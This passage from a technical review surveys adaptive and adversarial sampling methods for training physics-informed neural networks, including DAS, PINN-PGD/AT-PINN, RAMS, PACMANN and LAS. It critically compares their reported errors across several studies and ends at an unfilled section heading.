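Deep adaptive sampling (DAS), the method in *DAS-PINNs*, uses a neural network to represent the distribution. The target is a density proportional to the squared residual:

p*(x) = r(x)² / ∫ r(y)² dy

The square here has a justification, unlike the exponent in RAD. The training loss estimates the integral of r², and with uniform points this estimate is noisy if a few of them contribute nearly all of the total. Drawing points from another density p and dividing each r² by p keeps the estimate correct on average. If p equals p*, r²/p is the same at every point and the noise disappears. Nobody can use p* directly, because its formula contains the integral being estimated, but a density close to it still reduces the noise.

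The network is a normalising flow called KRnet. A normalising flow is an invertible function f that turns an input x into a vector z, where z follows a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∇f(x)|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. In one dimension, for example, f(x) = 10x turns a standard Gaussian for z into a Gaussian for x that is a tenth as wide and ten times as high. To draw a new point, DAS draws z from the Gaussian and runs the function backwards. KRnet borrows its structure from a map whose first output depends only on the first coordinate, the second output on the first two, and so on. This keeps the determinant easy to compute.

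DAS fits the flow by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p* to p, which is the average of log(p*/p) over points drawn from p*. Only the part with log p depends on the flow, so DAS minimises

−(1/N) Σ [r(xᵢ)² / q(xᵢ)] · log p(xᵢ)

The points xᵢ come from a known density q, which is uniform in the first round and can be the previous round's flow after that. Each point is weighted by its squared residual divided by q(xᵢ), so minimising the sum raises p where the residual is large.

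The direction of the divergence matters when there are several failure regions. If p is almost zero in a region where p* isn't, log(p*/p) is very large there, so leaving the region out greatly increases the divergence. The reverse divergence averages over points from the flow, so it can be small even if the flow covers only one region. *DAS-PINNs* uses the reverse divergence in some later rounds, but always fits the first flow to uniform samples so that it can cover all the regions.

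The method has two versions. DAS-R replaces the training set each round and divides each squared residual by the sampling density at that point, so the loss still estimates the original average. DAS-G adds the new points to the old ones and takes a plain average, which gives the difficult region more weight. DAS-R was more accurate on the single spike, and DAS-G on two spikes. In ten dimensions, both were far more accurate than uniform sampling and RAR, whose errors did not fall during training. DAS-G was steadier than DAS-R there.

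### What the flow has to learn from

A flow can represent two regions, or a curved one, without a preset number of components. But it can only learn a region's shape if the sampled points show that shape. In the ten-dimensional bump problem, the nearest of 200,000 uniform points is typically about 0.54 from the origin, where the bump is at about 6% of its height. For a network that returns zero, that point would have about two-thirds of the total weight in the first fit, and the nearest five together would have about 95%.

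The method still worked, probably because of the same slopes that helped the single Gaussian. A smooth density fitted to a few points around the origin also covers some of the space between them, so the next round's samples are closer to the peak and give the flow more to learn from. If the bump had no slopes, or if all five points belonged to one of several bumps, the first flow would have no information about the rest.

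The flow also takes time to train. In the single-spike experiment, it trained for 3,000 epochs each round, as many as the solution network. Gao and colleagues object that training the flow can take about as much work as solving the equation, and they prefer a Gaussian because fitting one takes almost no time. Their objection is fair for small problems where a Gaussian or a random pool would work, but it is weaker in ten dimensions, where uniform sampling and RAR failed completely.

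### Adding time

*DAS-PINNs for high-dimensional partial differential equations* (Singh and Silvester, 2026) extends DAS to time-dependent equations by treating time as another coordinate. The flow then models both where and when the residual is large, and a moving peak becomes a tube through space and time.

Their largest test was a bump in eight space dimensions that grows over time. DAS started with 10,000 points and ended with 50,000. The comparison run used 50,000 uniform points from the start and trained for the same number of steps. DAS reached a relative error of 0.088 near the centre of the bump. The uniform run's error was close to 1, because its output was almost zero everywhere. This isn't surprising, since there is only about a 2% chance that even one of 50,000 uniform points falls inside the ball where the fully grown bump is above half its height.

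In another test, a bump moved diagonally through six space dimensions. The relative error was 0.95 after the first stage of training on uniform points, 0.13 after one round of adaptive sampling and 0.046 after four. Some of that improvement must come from longer training and a larger training set, because the final network had trained for 15 times as many steps as the first-stage network. The high-dimensional tests also compare adaptive sampling only with a fixed set of uniform points. Random redrawing, which did well in *PINNeval*, would have been a more demanding baseline, though in eight dimensions it would need an enormous number of draws to hit the bump.

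### Mixing the residual with the solution

For some equations, the solution itself can guide where to put training points. The solution of the stationary Fokker–Planck equation is a probability density that describes the long-run distribution of a randomly moving system. A flow can represent this density directly, and an earlier method, adaptive deep density approximation (ADDA), draws its training points from the current solution. However, ADDA places hardly any points in regions where the current solution is wrongly close to zero.

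Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Solving stationary Fokker-Planck equations via adaptive sampling*, mixed points from several sources. In their first test, 50% came from the current solution, 35% from places with high residuals, 10% from old training points and 5% from the initial uniform distribution. To get the high-residual points, they evaluated 20,000 candidates, kept the 2,000 with the highest residuals and put a small Gaussian around each one. Using 2,000 separate centres never averages two failure regions into one. The width of the Gaussians still has to be chosen, and the best width differed between problems.

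They compared the mixture with ADDA and RAR on five problems in two to eight dimensions. The table gives the KL divergence from the exact solution, divided by the exact solution's entropy, for the two-dimensional problems. The mixture's figures are for its best width.

| Problem | ADDA | RAR | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0029 | 0.00081 | 0.00029 |
| Second | 0.00061 | 0.0097 | 0.000072 |

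RAR was more accurate than ADDA on the first problem but much less accurate on the second, so neither the residual nor the current solution is a reliable guide by itself. The mixture was also the most accurate in three, four and eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, its relative KL divergence fell below 0.01, but Chen and Zeng call its relative L2 error "substantial".

The search for high residuals covers only a box around the bulk of the current solution. If the solution has missed a peak outside that box, only the 5% of points drawn from the initial distribution, and any old points still in the training set, are likely to reveal it.

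### Adversarial adaptive sampling

DAS alternates between training the solution network and training the flow. Tang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Adaptive Sampling*, combined the two into one problem:

min over θ, max over p: ∫ r(x; θ)² p(x) dx

plus a boundary term. The solution network adjusts its weights θ to make the average squared residual small, while the flow adjusts the density p to make that average large.

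Without a further constraint, the best choice for the flow is to put all its probability on the single worst point. An average can't exceed the largest value, and only this choice reaches it. The solution network would then train on one point at a time. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the flow's objective:

β ∫ |∇p(x)|² dx

A spike in the density has steep sides, so the penalty discourages it. A large β keeps the density nearly uniform, and a small one lets it concentrate more on the areas where the model performs worst.

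The theory uses a similar limit on the slope of p. Under that limit, the largest average the flow can achieve is at most the ordinary loss multiplied by the sum of a constant and the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of squared residuals and the uniform distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Tang and colleagues prove that some sequence of functions drives the residual to zero while making its distribution uniform. A uniform residual leaves no small region where the model is much worse than average. But the proof assumes functions flexible enough to produce any smooth residual, and it doesn't show that alternating gradient steps on two neural networks will find such a sequence.

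The method is called "adversarial" because the flow and the solution network are trained against each other. The flow is trained on the residual's values at points drawn from an earlier version of itself, without using the residual's gradient with respect to the input. This makes it a density-based method, and like the others it needs to already have samples from regions where the residual is high. Adversarial search instead starts from a single input and follows that gradient to look for failures.

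## Adversarial search: following the gradient of the error

Starting from an input x, adversarial search looks for the point nearby where the model's error is largest. For a PINN, that means solving

max |r(x + ζ; θ)|, with every coordinate of ζ between −ε and ε

The search changes the input and keeps the weights θ fixed. In two dimensions, it can reach any point in a square of side 2ε centered on x.

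Attacks on image classifiers solve the same kind of problem, but they can keep the original label, because a slightly altered photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat. The correct output of a PINN changes from point to point, but its residual should be zero everywhere, so a collocation point can move without needing a new target. Boundary and initial points do need new targets. Shekarpaz, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *PIAT*, moved these points as well and recalculated the required value at each new position. Keeping the old values did not work well, because moving a point changes the correct output much more than slightly altering an image does. They aimed for a smoother network that generalises better and did not use the search to map failures.

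### PINN-PGD, line by line

The standard attack on classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the allowed area. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, adapted it to PINNs under the name PINN-PGD. (Despite the "descent" in the name, it climbs.) On a two-dimensional Poisson problem, they set the distance limit ε to 0.1, the step size η to 0.02 and the number of steps T to 20. The search from a point x works like this:

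1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each coordinate of x.
2. If the point is now outside the domain, move it back to the edge.
3. Start with a total shift g of zero.
4. Compute the gradient of |r| at the current position, x + g. Add η to each coordinate of g where the gradient is positive, and subtract η where it is negative.
5. Clip each coordinate of g to between −ε and ε.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until T steps are complete.
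7. Add g to x, and clip the result to the domain.

Step 1 adds a random shift because training lowers the residual at the training points themselves. Many of these points end up in small dips where the gradient is close to zero, and a search that started exactly there might not move. The limit ε applies to the distance from the shifted point, so a coordinate can end up as much as 2ε from its original value.

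Step 4 uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. In two dimensions, the point usually moves diagonally. The gradient has to be that of |r|, because increasing r would move a negative residual towards zero.

The printed algorithm differs from this list only in computing the gradient at x, which doesn't change until the loop is over. Followed literally, it would take all 20 steps in the same direction and leave the point at a corner of its square. A single gradient evaluation would give the same result. This looks like a slip in the notation, since the paper's general description of PGD recomputes the gradient at the current position. Li and colleagues also warn that a large η can make the search oscillate, which can't happen if the direction never changes. The formula in *PIAT* has the same slip.

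### One peak, step by step

Suppose the residual is exp(−100x²), a peak of height 1 at zero, and the search starts at x = 0.3 without a random shift. The residual there is 0.00012, and its slope is −0.0074. An ordinary gradient step multiplies the slope by η, so with η = 0.02 it moves the point by about 0.00015, while a sign step moves it by 0.02.

Ordinary gradient ascent would take about 130 steps to get from 0.3 to 0.2, but near the peak its steps would be too long. The slope at 0.1 is −7.4, so a step from there would be 0.15 long and overshoot to −0.05, and the next would go back to about 0.1. To settle on this peak, η would have to be below 0.01, which would make the search from 0.3 even slower.

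Sign steps move the point by the same amount, however far it is from the peak. Close to the peak, the point moves back and forth across it but stays within 0.02 of it, where the residual is at least 0.96.

With ε = 0.1, however, the search never gets that close. It reaches x = 0.2 after five steps, and the limit prevents the other 15 from moving it any further. The residual at 0.2 is 0.018, about 150 times its value at the start but less than 2% of the peak. A second search from 0.2 would reach 0.1, where the residual is 0.37, and a third would reach the peak. With the random shift, the first search could start anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 and would end between 0.1 and 0.3.

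### The outer loop

Li and colleagues call their full training method AT-PINN. It appeared in a journal in 2026 as WbAR, in *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack*. The loop is:

1. Train the network on an initial set of Latin hypercube points.
2. Run PINN-PGD from every point in the newest set, in the m sets before it and in the initial set.
3. Rank all the end points by residual and keep the N worst.
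4. Add these to the training set, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

On the Poisson problem, the initial set had 500 points, m was 1, and most rounds kept 1,000 new points. From the fourth round on, each round therefore ran 2,500 searches: 1,000 from the newest set, 1,000 from the set before it and 500 from the initial set.

Restarting from recent points lets a search continue over several rounds. In the example above, the point that stopped at 0.2 can reach the peak two rounds later, as long as retraining hasn't changed the residual much. Without these restarts, no point could move more than 2ε from the initial set in any coordinate.

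But recent points are all in places where the residual was high in an earlier round. Once the network has learned those places, its worst errors may be somewhere else, so the loop also goes back to the initial points, which are spread across the whole domain. In two dimensions they cover it well. Squares of side 0.2 around 500 scattered points cover about 99% of the Poisson problem's domain.

The searches add very little computation to training. In the fourth round, 2,500 searches of 20 steps each require 50,000 gradients. Retraining then takes 50,000 passes over 4,000 collocation points, or 200 million residual evaluations. Each search gradient takes longer than a residual evaluation because it needs one more derivative, but there are 4,000 times as many residual evaluations.

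The distance limit can also control the order in which the network learns. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the main obstacle for failure-informed sampling was the need to learn earlier times first. Li and colleagues therefore began by training on 500 points with t between 0 and 0.2, then set ε to 0.2 and let the searches move points towards later times. After four rounds, the points covered the whole interval up to t = 1. Some of this movement must come from the random shift, which alone can move a point by 0.2 in time.

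Starting points at late times would have been much less useful. When a PINN fails on this equation, it tends to return zero at late times, as it does on the convection equation, so after t = 0.5 the residual has little gradient for the search to follow.

### Moving points with an ordinary optimiser

RAMS, a method from Ouyang and colleagues, freezes the network and uses Adam, the optimiser that normally trains it, to adjust the coordinates of selected points so that the squared residual increases. If a point leaves the domain, RAMS moves it to the nearest place on the boundary. RAMS has no ε to limit the movement, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far a point can go. With the usual learning rate of 0.01, ten steps move each coordinate by up to about 0.1.

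RAMS can be combined with other sampling methods. With random sampling, Ouyang and colleagues kept 4,500 of 5,000 points fixed and moved 50 of the other 500 at each update, so most of the training set still covered the whole domain. With RAR, they drew 1,000 candidates, kept the 40 with the largest residuals and moved those toward higher residuals for five steps before adding them to the training set.

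Combining gradient search with RAR makes sense because the worst candidates in a pool are more likely than random points to have a useful gradient. The search can then move them to points that weren't in the pool.

### Moving whole functions

RAMS also works on models that take a function as input, such as a neural operator, a network that takes the initial state of a system and returns the solution. The network receives the function as a list of its values at fixed locations, called sensors. This makes the input high-dimensional, and the search can change each value separately.

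Without a constraint, the search produces jagged functions. These may have large residuals, but they are unlike anything in the training distribution, which in these experiments was a Gaussian random field. Functions drawn from such a field are smooth because nearby values are correlated, with a covariance such as

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. RAMS uses the same covariance to smooth the functions it has moved. It replaces the value at each sensor with a weighted average over all of them:

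new fᵢ = Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) fⱼ / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Suppose the sensors are 0.1 apart, l is 0.2, and the search has raised a single value by 1. Smoothing reduces that rise to 0.20 and raises the two neighbouring values by 0.18 each. In the examples that Ouyang and colleagues plot, functions fluctuate irregularly only when the search moves them without smoothing.

In the algorithm, the smoothing is applied once, after the last step, but in the text it is applied after each training iteration. Smoothing once seems more plausible, because each application also flattens features that belong in the function. With l = 0.2, a sine wave with one full period between 0 and 1 loses more than half its height each time, so almost nothing would be left after ten rounds.

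The search also added little to the training time on an advection equation, about 2.1% with 400 steps per update, although each update moved only two of the 200 training functions.

### Six ways to take a step

Visser and colleagues' method, PACMANN, moves all the collocation points every 50 training iterations and replaces any that leave the domain with new random ones. Visser and colleagues tried six rules for moving the points uphill on the squared residual, each with its own step size s.

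The table shows how far each rule would first move a point on the peak exp(−100x²), with s = 0.02:

| Rule | How it sets the step | From x = 0.3 | From x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | s × slope | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| Nonlinear gradient ascent | s × tanh(slope) | 0.00015 | 0.02 |
| Momentum | s × running average of slopes | 0.000015 | 0.015 |
| RMSprop | s × slope, divided by the root of a running average of squared slopes | 0.58 | 0.63 |
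| Adam | momentum and RMSprop combined, with a correction for the first steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Golden section search | narrows in on the highest point between x and x + s × slope | at most 0.00015 | about 0.1 |

The tanh function is never larger than 1, so it prevents the overshoot near the peak but doesn't speed up the search far away. Starting from 0.1, golden section search lands close to the peak, but from 0.3 its search interval is far too short. Adam's first step is the same length as a sign step at both starting points.

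RMSprop's running average starts at zero and adds only 0.1% of the first squared slope, so its first step is about 30 times s, which is much too long here. Adam corrects for the zero start. This difference may be why RMSprop's best step size was a tenth of Adam's on the two equations where Visser and colleagues compared the rules in detail.

Adam gave the lowest errors of the six, and Visser and colleagues recommend using it with five steps. The step size is harder to choose because the best value for Adam was 10⁻⁵ on the Burgers' equation, which describes a simple flow that forms a steep front, but 10⁻² on a five-dimensional Poisson equation. With a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 15 steps, a point moves only about 0.00015 per update, but it can travel about 0.1 over the roughly 700 updates in a run.

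If the step size is too large, PACMANN effectively samples at random. With step sizes near 1, Adam and RMSprop moved all 2,500 points out of the domain at every update. PACMANN then replaced them all at random, so the gradient contributed nothing and the error approached that of ordinary random redrawing. Someone who looked only at the error might not notice that the search had failed.

### Searching too far

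PACMANN's stated objective is to train the network against the set of points with the largest average squared residual. Finding that set exactly would put every point where the squared residual is highest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, deliberately trained against this worst case for a family of equations from control theory. If the training points are meant to cover a failure region, the search has to stop well before they all reach the maximum.

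Li and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional problem between 0 and π. One coefficient in its equation rises and falls every 0.25, so the residual has many small peaks. Two steps (T = 2) gave the most accurate results. With a step size of η = 0.02, two steps move a point by at most 0.04, which shifts the points towards the peaks but keeps them spread out. More steps brought the points closer to the tops of the peaks and left fewer on the slopes. An η of 0.04 located the peaks better, but they used 0.02 because they wanted points across the whole of each failure region.

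The spread also depended on m, the number of earlier sets to revisit. A larger m produces more end points for the same number of places, so only those at the highest peaks are kept. On this problem m = 0 was best. It is unclear which value the main experiment used, since its list of settings gives m = 2 and the parameter study gives m = 0.

The distance limit, ε, had the largest effect. Reducing it to 0.1 improved the result, while raising it to 0.4 could make training fail. Li and colleagues explain that the search may then reach a peak far from where it started. This explanation works only if these runs used many more than two steps. With T = 2 and η = 0.02, following the gradient moves a point by at most 0.04, and any further movement, up to the limit of 0.4, comes from the random shift. In that case, the experiment shows the effect of scattering the points and provides little evidence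 about searching too far.

These results all come from one problem in one dimension. Ouyang and colleagues also found that more steps could be worse. On a Poisson equation with varying conductivity, RAMS combined with RAR did better with 300 steps than with 400. On a wave equation with 100 training functions, 200 steps were better than 400. On the advection equation, accuracy generally improved up to 400 steps. The number of steps therefore has to be tuned for each problem.

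### Lower peaks

A gradient search climbs the peak whose slope it starts on, which may not be the highest one. Suppose the residual has the same peak at zero and another at 0.5 that is a tenth as high:

exp(−100x²) + 0.1 exp(−100(x − 0.5)²)

At x = 0.3, the slope of the lower peak is about ten times as steep as that of the higher one. A search that starts there with ε = 0.1 moves right to 0.4 in the first round and reaches the lower peak in the second. Only searches that start to the left of about x = 0.275 climb towards x = 0.

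This can help retraining, because if different points climb different peaks, the new training set covers several failure regions. In PACMANN's run on the Burgers' equation, clusters also formed on peaks with fairly low residuals, and these peaks had shrunk by the end of training. AT-PINN loses some of this coverage by keeping only the worst end points. If enough searches reach the higher peak at zero, it will drop the points at 0.5 until training has reduced that peak.

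### Flat surfaces

Far from a peak, the slope may be so small that gradient ascent barely moves the point. A sign step still moves it by η, but the direction may depend on small errors unrelated to the peak.

Suppose the network's residual also has a ripple of 0.001 sin(50x). The ripple is a thousandth as high as the peak at zero, but its slope reaches 0.05. The main peak's slope is smaller than that at points more than about 0.26 from zero, so a search that starts at 0.3 will often climb the nearest ripple. On a range from −1 to 1, only about a quarter of random starting points are within 0.26 of zero.

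So the chance of success depends on how far the slopes around a failure region extend (its basin of attraction), which can be quite different from the size of the region. AT-PINN's random shifts and repeated rounds give some points another chance, but on a flat surface those points only move at random.

Squaring the residual, as RAMS and PACMANN do, makes slopes far from the peak even smaller. At x = 0.3, the slope of the squared peak is 4,000 times smaller than that of the original peak. Adam mostly compensates by dividing by the size of recent slopes. But it also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and in PACMANN's formula this constant dominates once the slope falls below about 10⁻⁴. The squared peak's slope at 0.3 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so Adam's first step would be about 2% of its normal length. Sign steps are unaffected, because squaring doesn't change the direction of the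 slope.

### Searching without gradients

If the searcher can only measure the error at chosen inputs, the simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one coordinate at a time and see how much the error changes. In d dimensions, this takes d + 1 evaluations per step. A 20-step search in ten dimensions would need 220 evaluations for each starting point.

Even this fails if the only measure is whether the model passed or failed. That measure is constant throughout the passing region, so small changes to an input there usually don't change it, even when the failure region is close.

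## Experiments that compare the four methods in one and two dimensions

Li and colleagues compared AT-PINN with Latin hypercube sampling, uniform sampling, RAR and Gao and colleagues' Gaussian importance sampling. AT-PINN had the lowest error on all four test problems, but some details of the experimental design make the size of its advantage hard to judge.

### The AT-PINN results

The main test was a Poisson equation on the square from −1 to 1. Its solution has three ridges along x = −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and three canyons along y = −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Li and colleagues first trained a small network on 500 points for 200,000 epochs, where an epoch is one training step on the whole set. They then ran eight rounds, each adding 500 or 1,000 points and training for another 50,000 epochs. The final training set had 8,000 points.

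The other tests were the one-dimensional multiscale problem, whose coefficient rises and falls every 0.25, and the Burgers' and Allen–Cahn equations. The table gives the relative mean squared error, which is the squared error divided by the squared size of the solution. For the multiscale problem, it gives the mean squared residual instead.

| Problem | Latin hypercube | Uniform | RAR | Gaussian importance sampling | AT-PINN |
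|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 8 rounds | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Multiscale, 29 rounds (residual) | 0.47 | 0.0017 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.00029 |
| Burgers', 2 rounds | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Allen–Cahn, 8 rounds | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

RAR did worse on the Poisson problem than a network that returns zero everywhere, which would have a relative error of 1. Even AT-PINN's 0.33 is a poor result. The relative error is squared, so 0.33 corresponds to a typical error of 57% of the solution's typical size.

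The adversarial search worked well. Before the first round on the Poisson problem, the largest residual on a 256 × 256 test grid was above 6,000, and searches from only 500 starting points also reached residuals above 6,000. As training went on, the largest residual among the new points kept falling for AT-PINN, but rose between the fifth and eighth rounds for uniform sampling, RAR and the Gaussian method.

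The error in the solution fell much less than the peaks in the residual did. By the twelfth round, the largest residual had fallen by a factor of 1,700, to about 3.5, while the relative mean squared error had fallen by a factor of 17, from 4.27 to 0.256. The source term in this equation reaches about 200, so the largest residual was less than 2% of the source term's maximum, but the network's typical error was still half the size of the solution.

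The boundary may be responsible. Adding a constant to the network's output makes the solution wrong everywhere but leaves the residual unchanged, because the equation contains only derivatives. The boundary term in the loss has to correct this error, and searching for high residuals inside the square doesn't help.

### Unequal training

Li and colleagues trained the Latin hypercube baseline in a single run rather than in rounds. On the Poisson problem, it trained on all 8,000 points for 50,000 epochs, while the other methods had 600,000 epochs in total. Many of those epochs used smaller training sets, so the gap in residual evaluations is narrower, but the other methods still used 1.9 billion, compared with 400 million for the baseline.

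On the multiscale problem, the mean squared residual was 0.0017 with uniform sampling and 0.47 with Latin hypercube sampling, about 280 times as high. Almost all of that difference probably comes from the training schedule. In one dimension, Latin hypercube points are just uniform points with slightly more even spacing, and by the end there were 6,000 points for about 13 periods of the coefficient, which is plenty with either method.

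### Selected runs

The table gives one number per method, with no measure of the spread between runs. Li and colleagues also chose some of the runs by their outcome. Most of the Latin hypercube runs on the Poisson problem failed to converge, and the researchers plotted one that converged. The error in these runs varied so erratically that it could be much lower with 2,000 points than with 3,000.

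On the Allen–Cahn equation, Latin hypercube sampling, uniform sampling and RAR all converged occasionally. Li and colleagues plotted failed runs for Latin hypercube sampling and RAR but a successful run for uniform sampling, so the gap between 0.52 for RAR and 0.033 for uniform sampling doesn't show which method is better.

AT-PINN's advantage over the successful uniform run looks modest. Without the squaring, its error is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the uniform run. AT-PINN may have converged more reliably, which would be a more important benefit, but Li and colleagues don't report how often each method succeeded. Some of that reliability could also come from starting with points at early times, which addresses the main difficulty with this equation. The abstract of the published version, *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack*, lists high-dimensional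 Poisson equations among the test problems but not Allen–Cahn.

### Why uniform sampling beat RAR

Uniform sampling had a lower error than RAR on all four problems. This is surprising because RAR was far more accurate than uniform sampling on the narrow spike that Gao and colleagues tested.

Part of the explanation is that Li and colleagues used a weak version of RAR. It chose points from a pool only twice as large as the number it kept, so the new points could be at most twice as dense as uniform points anywhere. In the later rounds on the Poisson problem, RAR evaluated 2,000 residuals to choose 1,000 points, while AT-PINN computed up to 50,000 gradients. A pool of 50,000 would have required less computation than those gradients and raised RAR's limit from 2 to 50 times the uniform density. The extra computation would have been negligible compared with retraining.

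A small pool explains why RAR gained little, but not why it did worse than uniform sampling. On Allen–Cahn, the choice of runs is enough to explain the worse result. On the other problems, RAR may have done worse because it added no points in the half of the domain with the lower residuals, so the error could grow there. The differences could also be mostly noise.

The Poisson problem is also a poor test of finding rare failures. The bands where a ridge or canyon exceeds half its full height or depth cover about 44% of the square, so roughly 3,500 of 8,000 uniform points land in them. Uniform sampling still scored 0.91 with that many points in the difficult areas, which suggests that coverage was a smaller problem than the network's trouble learning from the points it had.

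### Adding gradient moves to existing samplers

Ouyang and colleagues separated the effect of the search more cleanly by running six existing samplers with and without RAMS. The samplers were random points, Latin hypercube points, Halton points, RAR, RAR-D and R3. They averaged each result over ten runs.

- On the Burgers' equation, RAMS reduced the error of random sampling from 0.181 to 0.010. It also reduced R3's error by about 80%.
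- On a wave equation, it improved all six samplers, by more than half on average.
- On the Poisson equation with the narrow spike at (0.5, 0.5), it reduced the errors by 40–95%.

These are relative L2 errors, without the squaring that Li and colleagues used.

Both runs in each pair use the same network, training schedule and number of points, so the difference in their results comes from moving the points. The comparison between AT-PINN and RAR does not isolate the effect of following a gradient, because the two methods also differ in where their candidates come from, how many they examine, and whether they return to earlier points.

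RAR also had a more reasonable pool in these tests. It kept 40 of 1,000 candidates, which allows up to 25 times the density of uniform sampling, and it still benefited from RAMS. Moving 40 points for five steps takes 200 gradients per round. The same computation would have added only a few hundred candidates to the pool, which seems unlikely to have helped as much.

The design is less useful for ranking the six samplers because their training sets had different sizes. Random sampling used 5,000 points, RAR ended with 5,500, and R3 used 2,500.

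Some of the gains may come simply from changing the points during training. Random, Latin hypercube and Halton points normally stay fixed throughout training, but RAMS moves 50 of them at each of 75 updates, so each of the 500 movable points moves seven or eight times on average. Even random moves could help, because the network would have to satisfy the equation in more places. Ouyang and colleagues did not include a run that redrew the same 50 points at random, which would have tested this.

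The results for R3 are better evidence that following the gradient helps. R3 already replaces many of its points with new random ones at every update, so new points alone are unlikely to explain why RAMS reduced its error by 80%.

### When every point follows the gradient

RAMS left 90% of the random points where they were, and AT-PINN kept all its earlier points. *Mitigating Instability in High Residual Adaptive Sampling for PINNs via Langevin Dynamics*, by Jeong, Seo and Hwang, tested a more extreme method that keeps no such points. This method, the worst-case training of Wang, Li and colleagues, starts new searches at every epoch, takes 20 gradient steps from each starting point, and trains on the resulting points.

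Jeong and colleagues compared this attack with random redrawing and with LAS, their own noisy form of gradient search. Each method used 1,000 points. The table shows relative L2 errors averaged over five runs with an eight-layer network. The errors appear to be percentages, because complete failures elsewhere in the results have an error of 100.

| Problem | Random redrawing | Gradient attack | LAS |
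|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers', one dimension | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Allen–Cahn | 2.54 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 1.64 | 5.70 | 2.68 |
| Schrödinger | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Convection | 0.30 | 73.87 | 0.34 |
| Burgers', two dimensions | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Heat, two dimensions | 0.18 | 14.29 | 0.26 |

The gradient attack beat random redrawing only on Allen–Cahn, where the results of random redrawing varied a lot between runs. The attack was far worse on the convection and heat equations. This fits the parameter study of AT-PINN, in which longer searches also gave less accurate results. The attack was also the slowest method because it repeats its 20-step search at every epoch.

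LAS avoided these failures, but against random redrawing it won three of these seven tests, lost three and tied one. It came third on the convection equation with eight layers, where RAD did better with an error of 0.25, although Jeong and colleagues write that LAS was always the best or second-best method on the one-dimensional problems.

### Samplers in a stronger training pipeline

Von Bargen and colleagues argue in *PINNeval* that comparisons of samplers are often misleading because the rest of the training is out of date. Many studies change one component and leave the others at basic defaults. Others combine a new sampler with a better way of balancing the loss terms, but test the older samplers without it. *PINNeval* describes the comparison by Jeong and colleagues as careful, but with errors too high for a competitive pipeline.

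Their own tests used a modest network with Fourier features, which turn the coordinates into sines and cosines to help the network learn fine detail. They trained it with SOAP, a newer optimiser than Adam, and balanced the loss terms automatically. Each sampler had 8,192 points and updated them at every training step.

The table gives the median relative L2 error of random redrawing over ten runs, followed by each adaptive method's error as a multiple of it. A multiple below 1 means the adaptive method did better. vRBA weights points based on their residuals and smooths those weights over time.

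| Equation | Random redrawing | LAS | vRBA | R3 | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Burgers' | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Allen–Cahn | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.084 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Ginzburg–Landau | 0.041 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | 0.017 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
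| Heat, five dimensions | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, five dimensions | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Random redrawing had the lowest median error on seven of the nine equations, and LAS had the lowest on the other two. LAS was clearly better on the heat equation, but on the wave equation its median error was only 1% lower than that of random redrawing, and the standard deviation between runs was about a third of the error. RAD, R3 and vRBA had higher median errors than random redrawing on every equation.

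Other parts of the pipeline affected the error much more than the sampler did. On the wave equation, the worst sampler had about three times the error of the best. Replacing the automatic loss balancing with fixed weights raised the error 12-fold. In a separate test, adding a second training stage with a quasi-Newton optimiser reduced the error by a factor of about 290. This type of optimiser uses an estimate of the loss function's curvature to choose its steps.

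### The same equation in three studies

Li and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and von Bargen and colleagues all used the same version of Burgers' equation, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows relative L2 errors. For Li and colleagues, these are the square roots of the reported figures.

| Study | Random points | With gradient moves |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.24 (AT-PINN) |
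| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.010 (RAMS) |
| Von Bargen and colleagues | 0.0000072 | 0.0000076 (LAS) |

The random points in the last study gave an error more than a thousand times lower than the best result in the other two. The studies also differ in their networks, training lengths and search methods, so the table can't show how much RAMS would help in the strongest pipeline. But it does show that a large gain from adaptive sampling can come from a baseline with a lot of room for improvement. Similarly, on the wave equation, RAMS more than halved the average error, while LAS made no real difference in the stronger pipeline.

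Li and colleagues describe a relative mean squared error of about 0.05 as the lowest anyone had obtained on the Burgers' equation with their network structure, which has about 3,000 weights. Von Bargen and colleagues reached a relative L2 error of 0.000013 with a network of 5,360 weights, so training probably limited the first result more than network size did.

### Why random redrawing did so well

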